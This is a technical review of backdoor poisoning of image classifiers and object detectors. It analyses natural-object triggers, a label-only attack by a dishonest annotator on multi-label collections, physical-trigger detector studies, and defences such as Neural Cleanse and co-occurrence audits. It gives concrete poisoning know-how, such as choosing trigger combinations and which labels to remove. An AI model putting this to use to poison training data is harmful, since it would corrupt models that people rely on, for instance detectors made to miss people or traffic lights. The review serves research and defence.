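Wenger and colleagues tested their sets by training models on them and measuring clean accuracy and trigger accuracy. They started from a ResNet50 network pre-trained on ImageNet and gave it a new last layer with one output per class in the backdoor set. They then trained only the last three layers, passing through the training images 50 times. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, was 0.00001. This approach needs few images because the earlier layers already respond to useful shapes and textures.

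Most of the sets had ten classes, at least 250 clean images per class and an injection rate of 0.2. The main results for each collection are averages over the three triggers in the earlier table of six sets. There were three models per trigger, and each was trained with a different target label.

### Accuracy on the found sets

| Percent | Open Images, clean | Open Images, trigger | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, trigger |
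|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79 ± 2 | 0 | 81 ± 2 | 0 |
| Backdoor, without the independent-set step | 58 ± 5 | 63 ± 8 | 59 ± 4 | 71 ± 8 |
| Backdoor, full method | 72 ± 1 | 68 ± 3 | 70 ± 3 | 58 ± 10 |

Training a model on relabelled photographs can plant a backdoor in it. With the full method, the models gave the target label to about two thirds of the Open Images photographs that contained the trigger, and to more than half of those from ImageNet.

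The backdoor also lowered clean accuracy by 7 percentage points for Open Images and 11 for ImageNet. Wenger and colleagues call this a small decrease, but it is large compared with their 2020 face experiments, where six of the seven triggers lowered the accuracy of VGG16, another standard classifier, by at most 2 points. Anyone with a comparable clean model would probably notice an 11-point drop.

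Even the models without a backdoor did worse than one might expect. ResNet-50 reached 81 percent accuracy here with about ten classes to choose from, while in Ramos and colleagues' tests it correctly labelled 80 percent of ordinary ImageNet validation images with 1,000 classes. Wenger and colleagues chose their training settings as a compromise between speed and performance, so better tuning would probably raise clean accuracy, though its effect on the backdoor is harder to predict. It makes sense to train a model on the clean images alone first and adjust the settings until its accuracy stops improving. Otherwise a weak result may be due more to the training than to the photographs.

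### Does the independent-set step help?

Wenger and colleagues conclude that including classes that often appear together lowers both clean and trigger accuracy. This fits the Open Images results, where choosing an independent set raised clean accuracy by 14 points and trigger accuracy by 5. For ImageNet, choosing an independent set raised clean accuracy by 11 points but lowered trigger accuracy by 13. They also argue that it gives a higher combined accuracy, but the sum rises only for Open Images, from 121 to 140. For ImageNet, it falls from 130 to 128.

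The sum of trigger accuracy and clean accuracy is a crude measure. In a test with ten equally common classes, a useless model that always gave the target label would score 100 for trigger accuracy and 10 for clean accuracy, a total of 110.

This may also explain the ImageNet result. When classes overlap, the clean labels are inconsistent, and the model may more often predict the most common label in the training set, which is the target label. That would raise trigger accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Counting the clean test images that receive the target label would show whether this happened, but Wenger and colleagues don't report that count.

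The changes in trigger accuracy, a gain of 5 points and a loss of 13, are also uncertain. The results without the step vary by 8 points in both collections, and the ImageNet results with it vary by 10. The gains in clean accuracy are much larger than the variation.

But those gains may not come entirely from a better backdoor set. Skipping the step changes which classes the model has to tell apart, and overlapping classes are harder to classify even without poison. Training a model on the overlapping classes without a backdoor would show how much of the drop comes from the overlap, but the published comparison has only one no-backdoor result per collection.

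Raising the link threshold also lowered clean accuracy, and that experiment was better controlled in one respect because it used the same trigger throughout. Together with the main results, this is fairly good evidence that independent sets protect clean accuracy, but the evidence that they strengthen the backdoor is weak.

### How the trigger and the network affect the results

Wenger and colleagues ran most of their further tests with jeans, which seem to be an unusually good trigger. With ResNet50, jeans reached a trigger accuracy of 71 percent in ImageNet, while the average for the three ImageNet triggers was 58 percent. If both figures come from the same settings, the other two triggers, chain-link fences and doormats, averaged only about 52 percent. In Open Images, jeans reached 75 percent, and the same calculation gives an average of about 65 percent for wheels and chairs. Sets built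 around other triggers will probably give weaker results than jeans did.

These are the results for jeans with four kinds of network:

| Network | Open Images, clean | Open Images, trigger | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| DenseNet | 74% | 67% | 71% | 64% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Inception | 70% | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The backdoor works in all four networks, so it doesn't depend on something specific to ResNet50. It is less clear whether ResNet50 is more vulnerable than the others. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each network and chose values from 0.00001 for VGG16 to 0.01 for DenseNet. In 2022, they reported a single rate for all models, which may have suited some networks better than others. All four are older convolutional designs, so the results may not apply to vision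 transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

The choice of centrality measure made only a moderate difference. Betweenness was the most consistent, but weighted degree did best on ImageNet. Closeness seemed to do best on Open Images, but its two usable triggers there had only six and seven classes, and choosing among so few is easier than choosing among ten. Testing whether ranking by centrality improves the backdoor at all would also require a comparison with triggers picked at random from those that pass the filters.

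### More poison and more classes

Wenger and colleagues varied the injection rate from 0.01 to 0.30 for both collections, with jeans as the trigger. Trigger accuracy rose with the rate, as expected. Clean accuracy also rose, which is odd because more of the training labels were false.

One possible explanation is that the models trained for longer. If the number of clean images stays the same, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.30 makes the training set about 41 percent larger, so 50 passes include 41 percent more weight updates. But this can't be the whole explanation, since models trained without poison had the highest clean accuracy. A few poisoned images may also be enough to disrupt learning but too few for the model to learn which object matters. With more examples, the model can link the false label more closely to the trigger, with less effect on clean images.

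Triggers found in existing images seem to need a higher proportion of poisoned data than a trigger that looks the same in every image. In the 2020 object experiment, which used the same yellow sticker every time, both accuracies levelled off at around 90 percent once the injection rate passed 0.05.

Adding clean classes weakened the jeans backdoor:

| Set | Open Images, clean | Open Images, trigger | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, trigger |
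|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans set alone | 77% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| With 5 random classes added | 71% | 68% | 68% | 64% |
| With 10 random classes added | 69% | 63% | 64% | 58% |

Trigger accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points with ten extra classes, a decrease that Wenger and colleagues describe as slight. The larger sets used 200 clean images per class, and the added images probably diluted the poison. The researchers also kept the same training settings, and they suggest that better ones could recover some of the loss.

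A large number of classes doesn't have to weaken a physical backdoor. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only photographs of the volunteers. Trigger accuracy was 100 percent for sunglasses and 98 percent for the bandana, but only 68 percent for white tape. In further tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95 percent. Unlike jeans in found photographs, these two objects look much the same in every picture and sit on the face, where a face-recognition model is most sensitive.

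### Why the photographed objects did better

With the yellow sticker as the trigger, the model reached 89 percent clean accuracy and 84 percent trigger accuracy at an injection rate of 0.2. Wenger and colleagues point out that the classes and trigger in this photographed set were much more uniform than in their found sets. The photographed set was also smaller, which should have made the task harder.

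The sticker experiment also used a different network, VGG16, which did worse than ResNet50 on the found sets. With VGG16 in both cases, the sticker set is ahead of the Open Images jeans set by 20 points in clean accuracy and 15 in trigger accuracy. Its leads over the main Open Images results are similar, at 17 and 16 points, so the difference in networks doesn't explain the gap.

But the sticker result may be too high, because the clean and poisoned images came from different places. Found sets avoid this particular problem, since their clean and poisoned images come from the same collection.

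A fairer comparison would keep the classes and the network the same. A researcher could edit the yellow sticker into some clean photographs from the Open Images jeans set, train a model on the result and compare it with the jeans backdoor. Any difference would then come mostly from the trigger, though editing might make the sticker easier to spot.

### The model may respond to something other than the trigger

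Trigger accuracy doesn't show which part of a photograph caused the model to choose the target label. This matters especially for found sets, because the objects in them don't appear together at random. Photographs of jeans, for example, usually include a person wearing them. If the poisoned photographs of guitars show people playing and the clean ones mostly show guitars on stands, a model can separate the two groups without relying on the jeans.

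The held-back test images can't reveal this, because they come from the same collection and contain the same pattern. Let a be the share of trigger photographs that show a person, and b the share of clean photographs that do. Suppose a model gives the target label whenever it sees a person and is otherwise always right. Then

$$\text{trigger accuracy} = a, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = 1 - b$$

If people appear in 90 percent of the trigger photographs and 10 percent of the clean ones, a model that responds to people instead of jeans can have 90 percent accuracy on both sets. It would look like an excellent jeans backdoor, but a photograph of jeans on a chair would not trigger it.

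Clean accuracy limits how broad such a cue can be. If half of the clean photographs showed people, the same model would have only 50 percent clean accuracy. In the Open Images experiments, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7 points, so the models can't have relied heavily on anything common in the clean images. "A person" may be too broad a cue for many classes, but a narrower cue such as "a standing person seen from the waist down" might not be.

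The claim that the 2022 models used such cues is an inference, and the published experiments don't settle it. Wenger and colleagues kept overlapping classes out of each set because of a related concern, that a model might link the target label to other objects. But the independent-set step checks only the classes chosen for the set. People stayed in the photographs even though Wenger and colleagues removed them from the list of triggers.

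Their heat maps of the image regions that led the model to predict the target label make the concern more plausible. The highlighted regions touched the jeans in only 41 percent of the Open Images photographs they tested, and the wheel in only 28 percent.

In the face experiments, Wenger and colleagues found that when the trigger was a pair of earrings, the model still focused on the middle of the face. Clean accuracy fell, and the model assigned the target label to many of the clean photographs it misclassified. They concluded that the model had linked that label to facial features unrelated to earrings. With DenseNet, the earring backdoor had a trigger accuracy of 85 percent but a clean accuracy of only 63 percent, so the high trigger accuracy partly reflected how often the model wrongly assigned the target label.

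A model can also learn a trigger too broadly, so that similar objects set off the backdoor. In the 2020 study, more than half of the 26 other accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50 percent of the time, with hats and headbands among the worst. These models had probably learned to respond to cloth on the head rather than to the specific bandana. Similarly, a model trained with jeans as the trigger might respond to any trousers.

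### Controls that separate the trigger from its surroundings

The cheapest control uses photographs that the collection already contains. For the guitar example, a researcher would sort the test images by whether they show jeans and whether they show a person, and measure how often each group receives the target label:

| Photographs of guitars | If the model uses jeans | If the model uses people |
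|---|---|---|
| No person, no jeans | Seldom | Seldom |
| Person in other clothes | Seldom | Often |
| Person in jeans | Often | Often |
| Jeans without a person | Often | Seldom |

The usual test compares only photographs with and without jeans, so it mixes the rows. The second row is the most useful because its photographs should be easy to find. Photographs of jeans without a person will be rare, and the researcher may have to take or edit some. Someone should also check the groups by eye, since a missing "jeans" label would put a photograph in the wrong row.

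The same photographs can improve the training set. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled pictures of the volunteers in five other bandanas and retrained the models. Other accessories then set off the backdoor much less often, but still did sometimes. By the same reasoning, the clean part of a jeans set should include people in other trousers, to help the model learn the difference.

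A researcher can edit a photograph to change only the trigger object. Repainting jeans as grey trousers, for example, leaves the person, the guitar and the room the same, so a model that has learned jeans as the trigger should return to the label "guitar". Adding jeans to a clean photograph tests the opposite change. Because any edit can disturb a classifier, the researcher should also make a similar edit to something irrelevant, such as repainting a shirt, and check that the label stays the same.

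New photographs are slower to produce but don't leave editing marks. The best design is to photograph each scene twice, with and without the trigger. For n scenes, the effect of the trigger is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i^{\text{with}} - t_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

where t is 1 if the model gives the photograph the target label and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 35 of 50 scenes receive the target label with jeans present, and 6 of the same 50 receive it without them. Trigger accuracy is 70 percent, but only 58 points of that depend on the jeans.

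*Just Rotate it* (2022) tests a backdoor triggered by the angle of a stop sign. The models trained on digitally rotated images, in which the background turned with the sign. The researchers then turned a real sign and took 30 photographs at each angle against the same background. The backdoor worked about as well as on edited images at most angles, so the models had evidently learned little from the tilted backgrounds. At 15 degrees, success dropped by roughly 15 to 40 percent.

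Testing in a new location can show whether a backdoor depends on the backgrounds in the training photographs. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues filmed some of their volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that did not appear in those photographs, and the backdoor worked on 95 percent of the images. This rules out the original backgrounds as the main cause. Similar headwear might still set off the backdoor, which this test could not check because the volunteers wore the trigger itself.

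### From the training collection to new photographs

Wenger and colleagues did not test their 2022 models on new photographs. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on edited or generated images and then tested it on photographs of real objects. Their model had five classes, with "dog" as the target label. The ranges cover injection rates of 5 and 10 percent for edited images and 10 to 50 percent for generated ones:

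| Training images and trigger | Clean accuracy, original test | Clean accuracy, new photographs | Trigger accuracy, original test | Trigger accuracy, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, tennis ball | 94–95% | 79–82% | 77–80% | 81–82% |
| Edited, book | 93% | 79% | 76–77% | 66–71% |
| Generated, tennis ball | Over 99% | 56–61% | 88–90% | 86–95% |
| Generated, book | Over 99% | 59–64% | 97–98% | 58–84% |

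Clean accuracy fell in every case, by about 13 to 16 points for edited images and much more for generated ones. The smaller drop is more relevant here because the edited images started as ImageNet photographs. It suggests that clean accuracy measured on images from the original collection is too optimistic, even when most of the training images are real.

The tennis ball worked as well on new photographs as on edited ones, while the book lost up to 9 points. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that tennis balls look nearly alike, but books come in many colours and thicknesses, so a new book may look unlike any in the training images. For generated images, they attribute the high trigger accuracy mainly to the larger triggers.

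The tennis ball may have had another advantage, because people often photograph dogs with tennis balls and the clean training images may already have linked the ball to "dog", the target label. The published accuracy tables don't include a model without a backdoor, which would have shown how often a tennis ball leads to "dog" without poisoning. The book is probably a better guide to how well a backdoor transfers.

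Jeans, chairs and wheels vary at least as much as books. But a found set contains hundreds of real examples of its trigger, taken by many photographers, so its backdoor may transfer better than one trained on edited books. Settling this would require a test with new photographs.

### Evidence from object detectors

Most recent work on physical transfer concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. A backdoor in a detector can change the name or make the box disappear. These results don't apply directly to classifiers, but the researchers tested detectors under much more varied conditions.

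The strongest results come from training on photographs of the real trigger. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt that cost about $3.50 to stop detectors from drawing a box around its wearer. They built the poisoned data from 552 photographs and tested the models on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, including footage of a crowded cafeteria. With three detectors that find and name objects in one step, average success was above 98 percent in nearly all of the six general kinds of scene. Distance and lighting mattered most, because they affect how clearly the camera captures the shirt. They also filmed people in shirts of the same style in other colours, a control that they say earlier work left out.

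Poisoned data alone did not work well on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, even at an injection rate of 3 percent. Ma and colleagues reached average success of up to 94 percent only by also changing the training procedure, which someone who only supplies a relabelled set can't do.

Training on pasted triggers gives less reliable results. *BadDet+* reports tests of several backdoors whose training images had a blue square edited onto traffic signs. The photographed test signs came from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. The table shows two methods that change only the training data, one to give signs a wrong name and the other to make them disappear:

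| Detector | Wrong name, edited signs | Wrong name, photographed signs | True name also given, photographed signs | Disappears, edited signs | Disappears, photographed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93% | 80% | 81% | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% | 94% | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| DINO | 94% | 80% | 22% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% | 82% | 22% | 65% | 36% |

The wrong name carried over to photographs fairly well, but the success rate is misleading for two of the detectors. Faster R-CNN gave the wrong name to 94 percent of the photographed signs and the correct name to 99 percent, because it often drew two boxes around the same sign. A classifier gives only one answer, so this problem doesn't arise with the found sets. Disappearance carried over much less well. The method proposed in *BadDet+* did better, succeeding on 60 to 85 percent of photographed signs, but it too requires control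 of the training procedure.

Ma and colleagues' data-only results are much better than these, which fits the idea that photographs of the real trigger transfer better than pasted triggers. The comparison can't prove this because the experiments also differ in the trigger, the detectors and the scenes.

Size is another likely cause of failure. *DETOUR* reports a test of a detector trained with a trigger 50 pixels wide. The backdoor worked 87 percent of the time when the trigger was pasted in at the same size, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was 10 pixels wide. The paper's main results use only edited images, so they are not evidence of physical transfer. They are still a reason to report trigger accuracy separately for small and large triggers, which is easy with Open Images because the boxes record the size of each object.

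Abbasi and colleagues also describe real-object triggers as effective but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *Phantom*, a 2026 conference paper, reports backdoors that are triggered by interactions between objects and remain effective in physical environments. Existing collections could also supply pictures of such interactions, but a list of objects wouldn't be enough to find them.

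Varied training examples seem to help a backdoor work from different viewpoints. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that backdoors with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the camera's angle and distance changed. The researchers then used a diffusion model to add basketballs that varied slightly in appearance to the training images, and a real basketball set off the backdoor in the physical test. Found photographs already have this kind of variety, which may lower trigger accuracy on the original test images but help the backdoor work on new ones.

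## Changing only the labels of a multi-label collection

The models described so far give each picture one label. A multi-label model names every object it recognises, so each training picture has a list of labels. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, planted backdoors in such models by editing only these lists. Their trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light in one picture. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who used reading glasses as a trigger in 2017.)

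"Clean-image" here means only that the pixels are unedited; images with altered label lists are still poisoned. Wenger and colleagues also used existing photographs without editing them, so Chen and colleagues' claim to have built the first backdoor of this kind holds for multi-label models but not for image recognition in general.

### The dishonest annotator

Chen and colleagues imagine a company that collects its own photographs and pays a labelling service to list the objects in them. The service can enter false labels for a small share of the images, but it can't edit, add or remove photographs, and it doesn't know what kind of model the company will train. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) adds a second source of untrusted labels, knowledge distillation, in which one model's outputs serve as training labels for another.

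The assumption is more realistic for a firm that runs the whole labelling job than for a single worker. Many people shared the work on MS-COCO. According to *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), annotators first assigned classes to each image, and a different group of workers later checked the outlines drawn around the objects. If 100 people split the labelling at random and 1,200 photographs showed the chosen combination, one dishonest worker would see about 12 of them, and the rest would keep their true labels.

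### Choosing the combination by counting

COCO's 80 object classes can form 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. Chen and colleagues narrow these down with two filters and then a judgement about harm.

The first filter keeps only short combinations. No COCO image has more than 18 classes, and most have far fewer. A computer can quickly check all 85,320 pairs and triples. Trigger accuracy also fell as combinations grew longer in a test of five combinations of two to six classes, each with 280 poisoned images.

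Chen and colleagues explain this by the images that show only part of a combination, which keep their true labels. Suppose that the backdoor should make the model overlook the traffic light. In a combination of k classes, the number of smaller groups that still include the traffic light is

$$2^{k-1}-1$$

Three classes give three such groups: the traffic light alone, with a person, and with a car. Six classes give 31. Every photograph in these groups trains the model to keep reporting the traffic light. Longer combinations also come from more crowded pictures, where the objects are probably smaller, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

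The second filter is the share of training images that contain the whole combination. With Y as the table of object lists and S as the combination, the count is

$$T_S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{i\in S}Y_{ni}$$

and the share is T_S/N. Someone who builds a single-label set can raise the injection rate by leaving out clean images, but the annotator has to take the collection as it is. The only way to get a suitable rate is to pick a combination that already has it. Among five combinations of equal length, trigger accuracy rose with the share, and Chen and colleagues judged 1.5 percent to be enough.

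The combination {person, car, traffic light} appears in about 1.5 percent of COCO's training images. Chen and colleagues equate 280 images with about 0.35 percent, which implies that the training set has about 80,000 images and that roughly 1,200 of them contain all three objects. For VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, two smaller collections with 20 classes each, they used {person, car}, which appears in 5 percent of the images.

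An annotator could choose a more common combination and relabel only some of its images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works less well because the images that keep their true labels contradict the relabelled ones. Ideally, the share of images with the trigger equals the share with false labels.

Several combinations may pass both filters. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker then picks the one that could do the most damage, so their example is a street scene. A researcher building a test set can choose whichever one suits the research question.

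### Choosing which label to change

Changing the lists can have three aims. For a photograph that shows a person, a car and a traffic light, they look like this:

| Aim | List after the change |
|---|---|
| None (true labels) | Person, car, traffic light |
| Make an object disappear | Person, car |
| Make an object appear | Person, car, traffic light, truck |
| Change an object's name | Person, car, truck |

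To choose the label, Chen and colleagues rank classes by conditional probability, the chance that a class is present in images that contain the combination. They add the class most closely related to the combination, here "truck", and remove the member least closely related to it, here "traffic light". The altered list still describes a plausible street scene.

Their formula works for the class to add. Taken literally, it fails for the class to remove, because every member of a combination is present whenever the combination is, so each has a probability of 1. A workable reading is the probability of one member given the others:

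$$P(i\mid S\setminus\{i\})=\frac{T_S}{T_{S\setminus\{i\}}}$$

Suppose that 1,200 images show all three objects, 6,000 show a person and a car, 2,000 show a person and a traffic light, and 1,800 show a car and a traffic light. Given the other two objects, the probability of a traffic light is 1,200/6,000 = 0.20, that of a car is 0.60 and that of a person is 0.67, so the traffic light is the one to remove. This reading also gives their choice for VOC, where they removed "car". Far more of those photographs show people than cars, so a car is less likely given a person than a person is given a car.

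### Results on VOC and COCO

Chen and colleagues trained ML-Decoder, which uses attention to find the image features relevant to each class, and ML-GCN, which uses a graph of how labels occur together. The attack aimed to make both models miss the car in VOC images or the traffic light in COCO images. Trigger accuracy here is the share of images containing the whole trigger combination for which the model leaves out that object.

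The usual measure of normal performance is mean average precision. For each class, the test images are ranked by the model's confidence score for that class. Average precision is 100 percent if every image that shows the class ranks above every image that doesn't. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all classes.

| Collection | Model | Mean average precision, no backdoor | Mean average precision, backdoor | Trigger accuracy |
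|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 95.2% | 93.7% | 88.1% |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 90.8% | 89.9% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 95.0% | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 90.1% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| COCO | ML-Decoder | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| COCO | ML-GCN | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96.1% |

Trigger accuracy was between 85 and 96 percent, and mean average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. The abstract's 98 percent is the highest value reached at any time during training. The table shows the models with the best normal performance, which a company would probably keep.

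Models without a backdoor also overlook objects. ML-Decoder missed the target in about 10 percent of the trigger images, and ML-GCN missed it in 24 to 37 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the backdoored models only on images that the matching clean model had got right. This removes most ordinary mistakes but probably not all, because two separately trained models rarely miss exactly the same images.

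They suggest that ML-GCN is more vulnerable because its graph already contains many people and cars without traffic lights, so a missing traffic light fits what it has learned. The results on VOC 2007 and COCO are consistent with this, but the two models are equally vulnerable on VOC 2012.

There is less evidence for the other two aims. Chen and colleagues tested them only on COCO with ML-Decoder, and published training curves that they describe as satisfactory. A test of the appearing truck should leave out photographs that really show a truck, for the same reason that a single-label test leaves out the target class. There may be many such photographs, because "truck" was chosen for being common in these scenes.

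They also tried a combination that rarely occurs, a car with a television. For this they dropped the rule against editing images, pasted televisions into the top left corner of car photographs, and removed "car" from the label lists. Trigger accuracy reached 91.8 percent at an injection rate of 4 percent. But the televisions were always the same size and in the same corner, in both training and testing, so this resembles a digital trigger more than a rare scene.

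### What the average hides

A mean over many classes is a poor measure of performance on any one of them. If average precision falls by 20 points for one class and stays the same for the others, the mean falls by 1 point in VOC, which has 20 classes, and by 0.25 points in COCO, which has 80.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, repeated the VOC experiments and reported the affected class separately. They ran Chen and colleagues' own code, but because the results depended heavily on the class attacked, they tried every label combination that covered 4 to 6 percent of the images. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with Xu and colleagues' own method for comparison:

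| Collection | Method | Trigger accuracy | Mean average precision | Average precision, source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Chen and colleagues | 87.5 ± 14.2% | 91.8 ± 1.1% | 74.8 ± 3.1% |
| VOC 2007 | Xu and colleagues | 67.5 ± 7.2% | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 93.5 ± 0.3% |
| VOC 2012 | Chen and colleagues | 85.2 ± 13.0% | 91.3 ± 1.4% | 72.6 ± 4.9% |
| VOC 2012 | Xu and colleagues | 70.1 ± 8.5% | 93.7 ± 0.4% | 93.4 ± 0.3% |

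The source class is the one whose images receive false labels. Its average precision is about 20 points lower with Chen and colleagues' method than with the newer one, which anyone who checked the classes one by one would see.

The re-test supports the original trigger accuracy by showing that {person, car} was a typical combination, though a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points means that some combinations did much worse.

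Xu and colleagues give no figures for a clean model, so the 20-point gap is between two backdoors. They were also promoting a rival method. They describe the older attack as moving images from a source class to a target class, which sounds more like renaming an object than making it disappear, so the two papers may not have measured the same thing. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap this large to these details, and simple arithmetic gives a similar figure.

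### Why false labels on real images cost accuracy

Suppose that cars appear in 15 percent of a collection's photographs, and the trigger, a person and a car together, appears in 5 percent. A third of car photographs then contain the trigger, in both the training and test sets. If the backdoor works 88 percent of the time, the model misses the car in about 29 percent of ordinary car photographs. If its car rankings were perfect before and it now ranks those photographs last, average precision for cars falls from 100 to about 75 percent. The mean over 20 classes falls by about 1.3 points, close to what Chen and colleagues reported for VOC.

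The loss in this example occurs because the backdoor activates during ordinary testing, where images of people standing near cars are common. A yellow square pasted onto a stop sign almost never appears in normal test images, so a backdoor that responds to it can stay inactive during an ordinary test.

Rong and colleagues describe the same effect for models that give one label per image. Their example is a training set in which every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the same false label. They call test images that already have the chosen feature "natural poisoned images". If a share p of the test images has the feature, the model gives the target label to a share s of those, and it would otherwise have labelled a share a of them correctly, then

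$$\text{loss of accuracy}\approx p\,s\,a$$

assuming that the model loses the correct answers in proportion. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy did fall as the share of false labels rose, though they call the drop slight. Xu and colleagues treat the cost as a general consequence of relabelling unedited images, since training and test images come from the same source. They also found that it can be made small, with clean accuracy falling by less than 1 point.

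Wenger and colleagues measure clean accuracy for the single-label sets only on images without the trigger, so it does not reflect this drawback, and the drop they found must have other causes.

An ordinary test set would include images with the trigger. In the earlier invented example, 120 of 620 guitar photographs show jeans. With the average results for Open Images, 72 percent clean accuracy and 68 percent trigger accuracy, the model would be right on at most

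$$\frac{500}{620}\times 0.72+\frac{120}{620}\times 0.32\approx 0.64$$

of all guitar photographs. Chen and colleagues' mean average precision includes the trigger images but spreads the damage over every class. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable, and a builder of either kind of set should report accuracy for each class, both with and without the trigger images.

### How this differs from a single-label set

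Building a natural backdoor dataset requires choosing the classes, discarding awkward photographs and setting the injection rate. A researcher could do this, as could an attacker who supplies the whole training set. Chen and colleagues' method requires only access to the labels. It also makes the poisoned set easy for a researcher to share and to undo, because the set consists of the original collection and a list of label changes, about 1,200 for COCO.

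In the single-label sets, the trigger is one object that changes the model's output for many classes, whereas here it is a combination of objects that changes the output for one class. In the disappearing version, that class is part of the combination. For example, {person, car} with the "car" label removed could equally be described as a backdoor on cars with a person as the trigger. Wenger and colleagues excluded such human-related triggers from their sets.

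Rong and colleagues object that an attacker can't trigger this backdoor at will, since it depends on photographs that happen to show the combination. This is a fair criticism if the attacker has to start from an existing picture. With physical triggers, though, somebody can usually arrange the scene easily, for example by standing next to a car. The greater problem is that the backdoor also activates when nobody intends it to.

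As with two triggers used together, the test set needs images that show only part of the combination. For the COCO trigger, these are images of a traffic light alone, a traffic light with a person but no car, and a traffic light with a car but no person. The model should predict the traffic light label in all three cases. Chen and colleagues don't report results for these groups.

An auditor can easily see the false labels in a single-label set, which may cover a fifth of the images. In the COCO set, about one label list in 70 is wrong, and the labels that remain on it are correct. Chen and colleagues say that such changes are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* partly supports this claim. It rechecked COCO's validation images and found 16,219 unlabelled objects but only 254 with the wrong class name, so a missing "traffic light" label resembles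 a common error, while a car relabelled "truck" resembles a rare one.

Those figures count objects, but a multi-label model is trained on one yes-or-no label for each class in each image. If annotators missed two of the three traffic lights in an image, "traffic light" is still on its list. The lists should therefore omit classes less often than the object counts suggest. *RePOPE* (2025), which rechecked yes-or-no questions based on COCO's labels, found more errors among the "yes" answers than among the "no" answers. This result doesn't show how often a visible object is missing from a list, because most classes are absent from most images.

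Checking every label would be slow. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) points out that an annotator has to answer a separate question for each class in each image, which makes almost 10 million answers for COCO's 122,000 images and 80 classes.

Counting label combinations is much quicker, and it should reveal the published version of this attack. Chen and colleagues' procedure changes every list that contains the whole combination. Removing "car" from every list that also contains "person" would cut the count for that pair from 500 to zero in 10,000 photographs, although both classes are common. The COCO version leaves no list with a person, a car and a traffic light, although each pair can still occur. If the aim is to make a truck appear, every list with the combination includes "truck". Nobody seems to have published a test of this check, but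 it needs only the co-occurrence counts that a builder of natural backdoor datasets already has.

An auditor can also compare the labels with the output of an independent model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied single-label CIFAR-10 images with 3 percent false labels, enough to lower clean accuracy by about 3 points. They compared each image's label with those of the most similar images. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the false labels, a wrongly labelled image ranked as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With a model that had not been trained on the labels, the figure was 97 percent. For object lists, the equivalent would be to run an independent detector over the photographs and check whether the traffic lights it finds are missing from the lists mainly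 when people and cars are also present.

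## Testing defences with these sets

Defences against backdoors examine a finished model, its training images, or each new image as it arrives. Wenger and colleagues tried five defences on models trained with their six main sets. Before the group's face experiments in 2020, researchers had tested four of the five only on digital triggers. The found sets can therefore show how much these methods depend on the trigger being small, artificial or the same in every picture.

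### Rebuilding the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse needs the model and some clean images, but not the training set. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. If a model has one, a small change to any image should be enough to produce the target label, while other labels should need larger changes. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a label t and search for a small change v that makes the model give this label to clean images. In simplified form, the search minimises the expression below, in which the first part is the average loss for label t, the second is the total size of the change, and λ sets the balance between them.
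2. Do the same for every other label, and record the size of each change.
3. Check whether the smallest change is far smaller than the rest.

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(t,F_\theta(x_i+v)\big)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

For the last step, *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives an anomaly index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\lvert s_{\min}-m\rvert}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

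Here s_min is the smallest size, m is the median size, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from m. An index above 2 is suspicious. Suppose ten labels need changes of size 30, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, 116 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the index is 70/14.826, or about 4.7. If the smallest size were 80 instead of 30, the index would be about 1.3.

The same paper says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 percent likely to have a backdoor. But the 95 percent describes how unusual a single size is, and the method picks the smallest of many. If the sizes in clean ten-class models followed a normal distribution, about one clean model in five would have at least one label whose size is more than two standard deviations below the average.

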